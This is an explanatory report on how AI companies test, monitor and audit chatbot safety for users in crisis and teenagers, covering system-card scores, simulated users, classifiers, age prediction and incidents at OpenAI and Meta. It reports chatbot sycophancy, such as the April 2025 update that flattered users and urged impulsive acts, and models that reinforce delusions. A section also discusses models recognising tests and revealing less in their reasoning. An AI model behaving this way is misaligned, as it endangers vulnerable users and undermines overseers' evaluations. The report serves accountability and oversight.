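At 74% agreement between the clinicians, kappa would be 0.48 if they rejected half the answers but 0.19 if they rejected a fifth. OpenAI's report gives the agreement rate but not the rejection rate, so readers can't calculate kappa.

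Clinicians will inevitably disagree about some answers. One psychiatrist may want a chatbot to question a delusion gently, while another may prefer that it leave the belief alone and address the fear. A score of 92% therefore shows agreement with OpenAI's taxonomy, and some clinicians would have set different criteria. The answers they disagree on would be especially useful to an assessor, because they show where OpenAI had to choose between clinical opinions.

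### System cards in 2026

The August 2026 card for GPT-5.6 includes several kinds of tests relevant to vulnerable users. Some score a single reply at the end of a fixed conversation. A set of under-18 tests, which OpenAI published for the first time here, applies stricter rules in six categories. In the multi-turn tests, a simulated user responds to the model, and OpenAI grades every message the model sends. These are the main results for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the card, and for the model it replaced.

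| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed conversation: self-harm | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Fixed conversation: sexual content involving minors | 93.9% | 92.2% |
| Under-18s: self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Under-18s: eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% |
| Under-18s: emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Under-18s: age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 72.5% | 86.5% |
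| Simulated user: mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Simulated user: emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Simulated user: self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% |

On self-harm, the score for fixed conversations barely moved, but the score with simulated users fell as the share of messages that broke the rules tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI acknowledged that the decline was statistically significant but released the model, citing online experiments in which undesirable replies had not increased. It said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

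OpenAI grades individual messages, but the whole conversation is what matters to a user. If each of ten messages had an independent 9.9% chance of breaking a rule, 65% of conversations would contain at least one violation, compared with 29% at the June rate. Violations probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make the true figures lower. The card doesn't report how long the conversations were or what share of them contained a violation.

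It also leaves out how many conversations each test used, how closely the graders agreed with clinicians, and whether results varied by language or between younger and older teenagers. Without the sample sizes, one result is very hard to interpret. The under-18 score for eating disorders rose by 17 points, yet OpenAI wrote that it had observed no statistically significant differences in these tests. By the usual standard, a rise that large would be significant unless each model was tested on fewer than about 50 independent conversations, so either the test was very small or OpenAI worded its statement loosely.

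In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three tests with simulated users and in all six under-18 categories, most of all in eating disorders and age-restricted goods and activities. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models released later that month, performed about as well with simulated users as their GPT-5.6 equivalents. If OpenAI compared them with the August versions, this result is not very reassuring about self-harm.

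These results go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both appeared in October, with sections on under-18s, simulated users and MentalHealthBench. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. An auditor investigating a harmful conversation would need the results for the exact version the user had. Even those could change. OpenAI corrected Astra's published scores on HealthBench, its test of health advice, 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

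Each company writes its own rules and chooses its own test conversations, so readers can't rank companies by comparing their system cards. Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, made comparison possible by testing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and five other developers with the same 157 simulated users. It published the results in August 2026. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. Newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, but they would still help with creative writing when details suggested it was about the user's own death.

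### Safeguards that fade in long conversations

A test with one question and one answer cannot detect problems that develop over a long conversation. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. After 200 messages of sympathetic replies to a man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him, it will probably give another sympathetic reply, even if it would have questioned the belief at the start.

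OpenAI has tried several ways of testing for it. In 2025, the company collected long conversations in which models were especially likely to fail, and estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable. In the system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI described very long test conversations that contained bad replies from earlier models. These test whether a new model can recover from a bad start. However, the new model did not write those replies, and might have led the conversation in a different direction.

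Simulated users solve this problem because the conversation develops from the model's own replies. Tests with them also detected the August decline on self-harm, which the fixed conversations had missed. But simulated users may not behave like real people. A simulated 14-year-old may write in full sentences and explain her feelings clearly, whereas a real one may send "idk" and change the subject. Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about real conversations to make its simulated users more realistic.

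Some dangers emerge only over several conversations. OpenAI has developed "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise such risks, but so far the summaries focus on self-harm and harm to others. Emotional dependence can also develop gradually, and a test that covers a single conversation is likely to miss it.

### A model as the judge

Companies use AI models as judges because people cannot read enough transcripts. Transluce's evaluation, for example, produced more than a million messages. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also describes using language models as graders. The judge checks each reply against the written definition and marks it as a pass or a fail.

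An automated judge can get the overall score right and still make serious mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are unacceptable, and the judge catches 40 of them, misses 10, and wrongly rejects 10 good answers. It correctly reports that 95% of the answers are acceptable, but it has missed a fifth of the unacceptable ones. If the missed answers all encourage delusions in subtle ways, the next model could get worse in that respect without any change in its score.

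Judges can also favour superficial features such as length. OpenAI found that HealthBench can reward longer answers, so it deducts about three points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Length matters because someone in crisis may not read past the first few lines.

A harder problem is that OpenAI uses the same taxonomies to train its models and to track their performance. A model may learn to meet a taxonomy's criteria without becoming equally good at helping people in situations the taxonomy doesn't cover. For its tests of resistance to manipulation, OpenAI generated half the prompts with an attacking model it hadn't used in training. It doesn't mention a similar precaution in its descriptions of the wellbeing tests.

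The main way to address these problems is to have people check the results. Clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies for OpenAI's 2025 report, and Transluce used human labels to check its automated judges. In the most informative check, clinicians and the automated judge would grade the same replies, with separate counts of the dangerous replies the judge missed and the good replies it rejected.

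### Testing the model without the product

OpenAI runs most of its wellbeing tests on the model without the surrounding safeguards, because it wants the model's own behaviour to be acceptable. Leaving out classifiers and crisis messages is cautious, since they should only make the product safer. But other product features can add risks. A memory feature may bring up an old disclosure at a bad moment, a persona may encourage romantic attachment, and a notification may draw a lonely teenager back into a conversation at midnight.

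In August, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for disallowed sexual content fell from 97.0% to 91.4%. OpenAI said an additional safeguard outside the model prevents graphic erotic content from reaching users. That may well be true, but an assessor would need results from the complete product to check it, because the score covers only the model.

OpenAI has begun to close this gap. It ran Astra's under-18 tests with the protections for that age group switched on. It also used a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations when it tested how Astra handled ambiguous signs of self-harm and violence. Outsiders may still judge a product unsafe even if it scores well. In October, Common Sense Media found that the teenagers' version of ChatGPT failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

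OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare their consumer apps with the programming interfaces that most outside testers use. Transluce found that, apart from banners directing people to help, models were not generally safer in the apps. This suggests that tests through these interfaces are a reasonable guide to how those companies' apps answer someone in crisis. The finding is much weaker evidence about another operator's companion app, which has its own persona and memory. That operator needs its own tests, perhaps with a teenager's account, memory switched on, and several weeks of simulated use.

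### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. Test conversations can contain clues, such as a crisis that develops too neatly or a user who mentions every important symptom. OpenAI checks the reasoning that a model writes before it answers for signs that it has recognised a test.

In September 2026, OpenAI published figures for simulations based on its employees' coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 8.8% of these simulations, compared with 4.8% for GPT-6 Sol and 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the employees' original work was 0.75%. OpenAI then excluded every task in which any of the three models showed such awareness. GPT-6 Sol still received about 37% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, so awareness visible in the models' reasoning did not explain the improvement.

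That method may not work as well for conversations about mental health. OpenAI ran its August wellbeing tests at the lowest level of reasoning, which probably left much less written reasoning to search. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so finding no suspicion there is weaker evidence than before that the model didn't suspect a test. OpenAI's descriptions of the wellbeing tests in the August and September cards don't include how often the models suspected they were being tested.

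In the August results on self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol got worse in the simulated conversations, while OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies in its experiments with real traffic. This does not fit the pattern of a model that behaves well only when it is being tested. The simulations may have been too harsh, or the measurements of real use may have missed some bad replies. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare the simulated conversations with similar real ones, which depends on how well it can detect a crisis in real use.

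## How do companies detect harm once people are using the product?

AI companies detect harm in real use mainly by running classifiers over conversations. OpenAI also employs reviewers who read the most worrying conversations and can alert a parent, a friend or the police. But so few conversations involve a crisis that even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms, which limits what a company can safely do about a flagged conversation.

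### From a message to an alert

Suppose a 16-year-old whose ChatGPT account is linked to her mother's writes, "i won't be around for my birthday anyway". A classifier scores the message, and the software compares the score with a threshold. A company can set several thresholds, perhaps a low one for a more careful reply and a much higher one for alerting her mother.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the company's detection tools, including classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which finds copies of known files. Anthropic runs a suicide and self-harm classifier on Claude.ai. The classifier also flags fiction about suicide, so a novelist may trigger it as easily as someone in danger.

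The chatbot's reply is the easiest thing for a company to change. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had begun rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models. ChatGPT also displays local crisis lines. On Claude.ai, a flag triggers a banner with helplines from ThroughLine, whose directory covers more than 170 countries. Character.AI has shown a similar pop-up since 2024.

At OpenAI, a flag can also lead to human review. Trained staff read the message, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern over time, then dismiss the case, act against the account or escalate it. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, a small team looks for signs of acute distress, according to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*. If the team finds them, the parent receives an email, text or push notification with the general concern and sources of help, but no transcript. The teenager can prevent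 this by unlinking the accounts, though OpenAI would tell the parent that they had been unlinked.

Adults can nominate one person to receive a similar alert. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the chosen person must first accept an invitation. When the system detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with that person. A reviewer checks every notification before it goes out, and the company aims to complete this review in under an hour.

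OpenAI contacts the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people, so it would not normally report the 16-year-old's message. The standard has changed. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, wrote to Canada's AI minister after an attack by someone whose account the company had banned but not reported.

 

The company had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention a target, a method and a time. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria, and promised that it would periodically reassess the thresholds in its automated systems.

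The last step is to record what happened. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries as short, factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier warning signs. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious concern. These notes help the chatbot respond to the next message, but an auditor would need a fuller log that includes the score, the threshold used, the model version, the reviewer's decision and the time of each step.

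The table compares what the two companies state in these documents. The entries for Anthropic come mainly from its published protocol on suicide and self-harm.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | Yes | Yes, on Claude.ai |
| Change of model or reply | Reroutes some conversations to safer models | Trains Claude to respond with care; rerouting not mentioned |
| Crisis referral | Local helplines | Banner with local helplines |
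| Human review | Trained reviewers assess flags | Not mentioned for self-harm flags; internal procedures for concerns that users or third parties report |
| Notice to another person | Linked parent or trusted contact | Not mentioned |
| Report to police | Imminent and credible risk to others | Not mentioned |
| Record | Temporary safety summaries | Not mentioned |

Outside tests suggest that OpenAI's alerts often fail to reach parents. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which the advocacy group Common Sense Media published in October 2026, reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent received an alert. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports four alerts across the institute's wider testing, all on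 accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI later disclosed that its systems can take several hours to activate on a newly linked account, but the testers also saw failures well after that.

Those results would fit a system that sends alerts only after evidence accumulates. Waiting reduces false alarms but can miss a teenager's first disclosure. The testers could not tell whether the classifier, the threshold or the reviewers had stopped the alerts, but the company's own log should record this.

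### How do companies estimate a user's age?

Protections for teenagers work only if the company knows which users are teenagers. The simplest form of age assurance is to ask, as Claude.ai does by requiring users to confirm that they are 18 or over, but a child can lie. If a user later mentions being under 18, Anthropic's classifiers flag the account for review, and the company disables it if staff confirm that it belongs to a minor. Anthropic has also said it is developing a classifier to detect subtler signs of a user's age.

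A phone or app store can also pass on a user's age. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that under California's Digital Age Assurance Act, the operating system collects an age when someone sets up an account. An app must request a signal that places the user in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The signal can't establish the age of someone who opens the chatbot in a web browser. It may also be wrong if a child borrows a parent's phone or someone entered a false age at setup.

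OpenAI began predicting users' ages from their behaviour in January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals including how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. The company's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics of conversation. OpenAI says it defaults to the safer experience when it is not confident about someone's age.

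Adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers can correct the error through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona compares the selfie with the photo on the ID. OpenAI says Persona deletes these images within seven days and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate.

The best-known error rate comes from a March 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report, which found that OpenAI's system had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults (cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*). Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* gives the same figure, but from the same report, so it is not independent confirmation. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. If the 12% applied to all of them, the system would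 have mistaken 12 million minors for adults.

The number who missed out on protection could have been lower, because OpenAI automatically protects teenagers who give their true age. But the error rate could be higher among those who lie, since stated age is one of the signals used to predict age. An assessor would want a separate error rate for minors who registered as adults, because they are the most important users for age prediction to identify.

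The institute's testers tried to imitate such users. Fowler describes how they sent about 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults, with references to puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. OpenAI's system never moved the accounts to the teenagers' version, even after the testers repeatedly wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. This doesn't give an error rate for real teenagers, because adult testers may not behave like children in other ways, such as when they use the chatbot. Still, a user's statement that she is 13 is much stronger evidence of her age than the time of day she writes.

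TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the system has also placed some adults in the teenagers' version, and that they objected to giving up privacy to prove their age. Making the system classify users as minors more readily would probably make this error more common. If it misclassified 2% of a billion adults, 20 million people would have to accept restrictions or verify their age.

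When age prediction correctly identifies a user as a teenager, it turns on ChatGPT for Teens. The Youth AI Safety Institute describes this version as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, not a separate model. It reduces exposure to graphic violence, dangerous challenges, sexual or violent role-play and extreme dieting. It also adds break reminders, a warning before some image uploads, and a study mode that guides pupils through a problem. Parents who link accounts can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off saved memories, which are on by default.

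OpenAI said at the launch that it was adding parental notifications about eating disorders, but its help page on parental controls mentions notifications only for serious self-harm concerns and for bans over violent conversations. A parent relying on that page would not know whether to expect an alert about an eating disorder.

### How many users show signs of crisis?

A prevalence estimate is the estimated share of users or conversations that show a given sign of risk. OpenAI published three in October 2025. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* pointed out that these small percentages meant millions of people every week. The last column below assumes 800 million weekly users, roughly the number ChatGPT had at the time.

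| Sign of risk | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice. OpenAI made the estimates by using its detection systems to search real conversations for the signs defined in its taxonomies. It called the results an initial analysis that might change materially. It did not give a margin of error, the number of conversations it examined, or the error rates of its detection systems.

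Part of the uncertainty comes from definitions. For suicide, OpenAI's figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while its figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The 16-year-old's remark about her birthday might therefore count towards the message figure but not the user figure. Including people like her would raise the user figure above 0.15%, perhaps by a lot, even if users behaved no differently.

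The share of users affected also depends on the period measured. If 0.15% of users show these signs each week, the monthly figure is also 0.15% if they are the same people every week, but about 0.6% if they are different people each week.

False alarms can have an even larger effect. The share of users that a classifier flags is:

flagged share = (true share × catch rate) + (share not at risk × false-alarm rate)

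Suppose the classifier catches 95% of people at risk and flags 0.15% of all users. If it never raises a false alarm, the true share of users at risk is about 0.16%. If it wrongly flags one in every 1,000 people who are not at risk, the true share is about 0.05%, a third as large. A company can correct for this if it knows the false-alarm rate precisely. OpenAI did not say whether it had made this correction.

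Ten months later, *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still cited OpenAI's figure of 0.01% of messages for psychosis or mania. It contrasted this with a Common Sense Media finding that 72% of teenagers had used chatbots as companions. The first figure is the share of messages in one week that suggest an emergency, while the second is the share of teenagers who have ever used a chatbot in a broadly social way. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, the researchers proposed separate counts for crises, requests for help framed in clinical terms, and broader emotional use. That would make it much harder for a company to choose whichever definition gave the most convenient number.

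### Why most flags can be wrong

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, about as many as ChatGPT had in late 2026, and 0.15% of them, or 1.8 million people, are at risk. If the company sets its classifier at a lower threshold, it catches 95% of those at risk but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. At a higher threshold, it catches 70% and wrongly flags 0.05%.

| Result each week | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
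|---|---|---|
| People at risk whom it catches | 1.71 million | 1.26 million |
| People at risk whom it misses | 90,000 | 540,000 |
| Other people whom it wrongly flags | About 12 million | About 600,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | About one in eight | About two in three |

With the lower threshold, most flags are wrong because people who are not at risk outnumber those who are by more than 600 to one. Wrongly flagging 1% of the larger group produces far more flags than correctly flagging 95% of the smaller one. OpenAI makes the same point with the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a very accurate test for it may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

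The right threshold depends on what the company does next. An unnecessary helpline banner only briefly irritates the user, so the lower threshold may be reasonable for that. An unnecessary call to a parent could expose a child to punishment, and an unnecessary police visit could be dangerous. A company therefore needs to set and justify a separate threshold for each action.

Human review can remove many false alarms, but reviewers can't read everything. The lower threshold produces 13.7 million flags a week. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 1.1 million hours, the full-time work of some 33,000 people. Even if a perfect classifier flagged only the 1.8 million people at risk, the company would need more than 4,000 reviewers. OpenAI describes the teams that review its safety notifications as small.

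The workload for those notifications is lower because they cover only families that have linked accounts and adults who have named a contact. If 1% of users had signed up and were typical of all users, the lower threshold would require about 330 reviewers. But the company could not notify anyone about the other 99% in this way, however good the classifier was. A risk assessment that relied on these alerts as a safeguard would need to record how many users had signed up.

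Missed cases are harder to study than false alarms because reviewers read only the conversations that the classifier flags. With the lower threshold, the 90,000 missed people would be among almost 1.2 billion others, so staff who sampled unflagged users at random would have to check about 13,000 of them to find one. They would find missed cases more efficiently by sampling heavily from conversations that scored just below the threshold, and taking a smaller random sample of the rest in case the classifier misses some types of crisis altogether.

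### The privacy cost

A company has to scan everyone's conversations to find the few users in crisis. In the example, the lower threshold would flag 12 million people a week who were not at risk, and a reviewer might then read what some of them had written about their health, family or sex life. OpenAI says it limits reviewers' access, keeps that access within secure systems and requires reviewers to keep what they read confidential. These controls make a leak less likely, but they don't stop reviewers from reading private conversations.

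A mistaken flag can also affect later conversations. In more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI's safety summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An average can hide a small number of serious errors, such as a note that a user planned to hurt herself when she was actually worried about her sister. OpenAI found no meaningful loss of quality in ordinary chats, but an assessor should also ask how many summaries contained such errors.

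Anthropic's banner is less intrusive than an alert to a parent, because no one has to read the conversation and no one else learns about it. But a user in danger must then seek help alone. Which approach is better depends partly on how people react to monitoring. A teenager who knows that ChatGPT might alert her mother could get help sooner, or she could stop mentioning how she feels.

OpenAI analyses when and how people use ChatGPT to predict their age, but it stops predicting a user's age once another company, Persona, has verified it. An adult who objects to this analysis can therefore opt out, but only by giving Persona a photograph of their face or an identity document.

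Governments can also ask for conversations that a company has kept. OpenAI (2026) says it will disclose user data only under valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that someone faces death or serious injury. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in the previous six months, and 28 emergency requests, up from 10. In the earlier period, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests and one of the 10 emergency requests. These numbers are small for a product of ChatGPT's size, and they do not show how many of the conversations a classifier had flagged.

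## What have companies done when their own checks found a problem?

Companies have sometimes gone ahead despite warnings from their own staff or systems. OpenAI admits that it released an over-agreeable version of ChatGPT in April 2025 although some of its testers had doubts. It also admits that two months later it banned the account of a person who went on to commit a mass killing, but did not tell the police. Court filings contain similar claims about Meta's companion chatbots and about ChatGPT's conversations with a 16-year-old who killed himself, but the companies dispute these claims.

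The evidence for these cases varies in strength. An admission is usually reliable, because companies have little reason to invent their own mistakes. Courts make findings after hearing witnesses from both sides. A complaint gives only the plaintiff's side. The internal messages it quotes may be genuine, but the plaintiff's lawyers chose which ones to include.

### OpenAI's over-agreeable update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. The company acknowledged these facts in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

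The problem began in the stage of training where the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

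Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests and asked experts to try the model. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other people's. The automated results were good and users liked the model, but some of the expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made that work part of the release process.

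OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's impressions. It released the update because of users' response and later described this as "the wrong call". Its account does not name the person who decided.

The A/B test was particularly poor at measuring the effect on vulnerable users. Someone in a manic episode may be delighted with a chatbot that endorses a reckless plan, and their approval would count as a success in the test.

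Monitoring after the release worked better. Within two days of completing the rollout, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its instructions that night. The next day they began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI did not say how many people in crisis had used the update in the meantime.

OpenAI promised to treat personality and similar behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. The release of GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 tested that promise. OpenAI went ahead on the basis of experiments with real users, although the model had a lower self-harm score with simulated users. The experiments examined the replies themselves and not only whether people liked them, so OpenAI didn't simply repeat its earlier mistake. But it again gave more weight to a good result from real use than to a warning from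 another check.

### Meta's chatbots and the New Mexico trial

Meta's case is harder to interpret because the court rulings against the company are mostly about social media. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children on its platforms. Before the trial, the state obtained internal messages about Meta's companion chatbots, and these messages became public in January 2026. According to Reuters, they indicate that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg approved giving minors access to the chatbots, although safety staff had warned that the chatbots were capable of sexual interactions.

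Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that Zuckerberg objected to chatbots having explicit conversations with minors but also rejected parental controls. The evidence includes an exchange between two unnamed employees, one of whom wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off". An employee's description is weaker evidence than a record of the decision, which would show the options Zuckerberg saw and the reasons he gave.

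Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the state's portrayal was inaccurate and relied on selective information, according to IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*. The state obtained the messages from Meta through legal discovery, so the dispute is mainly about what they mean and what the state left out. The claim that Zuckerberg overruled his safety staff remains an allegation. It is consistent with Meta's leaked rulebook, which had allowed romantic conversations with children, but the rulebook doesn't show what he knew.

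*Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (Axios, February 2026), published during the trial, reported on tests that a Meta product had failed. Since Meta had not released the product, its checks may have worked. An assessor would need to know whether the tests caused Meta to hold the product back, and whether the chatbots that teenagers were already using had passed the same tests.

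A New Mexico jury found in March that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty for each violation, $375 million in total. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid found that Meta's platforms had substantially contributed to a public nuisance. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* puts the total award at $942 million and lists five years of court-supervised reforms. Newsday reports that Meta disagreed with the jury's verdict and said it would appeal.

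These rulings contain very little about chatbots. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), only one of the 79 numbered findings of fact is about them. It cites an expert's testimony on how adults and adolescents can misuse Meta's chatbots for sexualised interactions. None of the findings of fact mentions Zuckerberg's decision about companions or the failed tests.

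The court found that Meta's internal research had revealed problems affecting teenagers on Instagram. In June 2019, an internal document reported that teenagers made up 26% of the people recommended to "groomers", adults who approach children to abuse them. A 2022 presentation reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use. The court found that Meta had designed features to optimise engagement and that these "were and are harmful to teenagers". By the court's findings, the features remained in use years after Meta's staff had measured some of the problems.

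### The flags on Adam Raine's messages

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August and amended their complaint in October. Ostrovsky (2025) reports that, according to the family's lawyers, the amendment changed the allegation from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. What OpenAI's systems detected and what its managers knew have therefore become central to the case.

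In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, Adam's family alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, including 181 with a confidence score above 50% and 23 with a score above 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was 16. According to the family, OpenAI still never stopped a conversation, and its moderation tool gave a risk score of zero to the last image he uploaded, which showed that he was in immediate danger.

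An auditor would first want to know whether these scores came from OpenAI's logs. If someone instead ran the messages through the moderation tool after Adam's death, the scores show only what OpenAI's systems could have registered, not what they did register at the time.

The increase in flags is also hard to interpret because, by the family's account, Adam's use of ChatGPT grew about as fast, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April. A system that tracked the proportion of flagged messages might have shown little change. But if OpenAI had sent every message that scored above 90% to human reviewers, they would have had 23 chances to read what he was writing.

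In the complaint, the family also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week so that it could launch the model in May 2024, the day before a Google event. They allege that chief executive Sam Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. The lawyers cite press reports for the one-week figure. They also cite OpenAI's preparedness team, which acknowledged that the process was "squeezed". That team assesses catastrophic risks, so its remark doesn't establish that OpenAI cut short any tests on suicide.

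The complaint's test scores are more informative. GPT-4o scored 100% on a self-harm test made up of single questions. It scored 73.5% when OpenAI tested it on whole conversations, in results published with GPT-5 in August 2025. The family accuses OpenAI of concealing the weakness, but the company may not have measured it before launching GPT-4o. Some of the drop could also be because the test conversations were harder, not just longer.

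OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Claims Journal (2025), OpenAI said in a court filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it. However, on the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. In the same statement, Gizmodo reports, OpenAI also admitted that there had been cases "where content that should have been blocked wasn't".

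The flags and the referrals to help could both be real, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line and give a dangerous answer 20 messages later. A count of referrals does not show whether ChatGPT's later answers were safe, or whether anyone at OpenAI learned that one teenager had needed so many.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account. The following February, according to police, the 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge before taking her own life (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). The danger was mainly to other people, but the case shows what can happen after a company's reviewers read a worrying conversation.

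O'Leary confirmed the main facts in her letter to Canada's AI minister. Reviewers considered whether the account had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether to refer it to the police. They banned it but did not refer it, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI found that she had used a second account, which its system for finding repeat offenders had missed.

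Other details are less certain. Owen and Hayes write in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that OpenAI's systems flagged the conversations several times that June. Attack of the Fanboy, citing Politico, reports that some employees had also raised the writings internally. O'Leary's letter doesn't mention disagreement among staff. If staff did disagree, the review file should show who objected and who made the final decision.

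In her letter of 26 February 2026, she wrote that OpenAI had begun working with experts "several months ago" on the criteria under which it would now report the account. She did not say when the new criteria took effect or whether anyone reviewed old cases. If OpenAI had adopted them before the attack on 10 February, it could have used them to review accounts it had already banned.

*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting. Canadian officials then summoned OpenAI's safety team and warned that they would regulate if the company did not change. Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to finding ways to prevent similar tragedies, according to DW.

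OpenAI set its own threshold for contacting the police. In a separate lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts accept that argument, companies may still largely decide for themselves when to report a dangerous user, unless legislators intervene.

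### The dispute over adult content

The evidence is weakest for OpenAI's dispute with its wellbeing advisers. In October 2025, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. He wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could safely relax its restrictions in most cases. The Decoder later reported that the company's wellbeing advisers had warned against an erotic mode. Altman's announcement is public, but the advisers' warning comes from a press account of private advice, and no admission or court finding confirms it.

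OpenAI's wellbeing council is only advisory, so the company could overrule an objection without breaking its own rules. The Raines' lawyers also allege that none of the council's eight members specialised in suicide prevention or acute mental health care. If that is true, OpenAI could have followed all the council's advice and still missed some risks to people in crisis.

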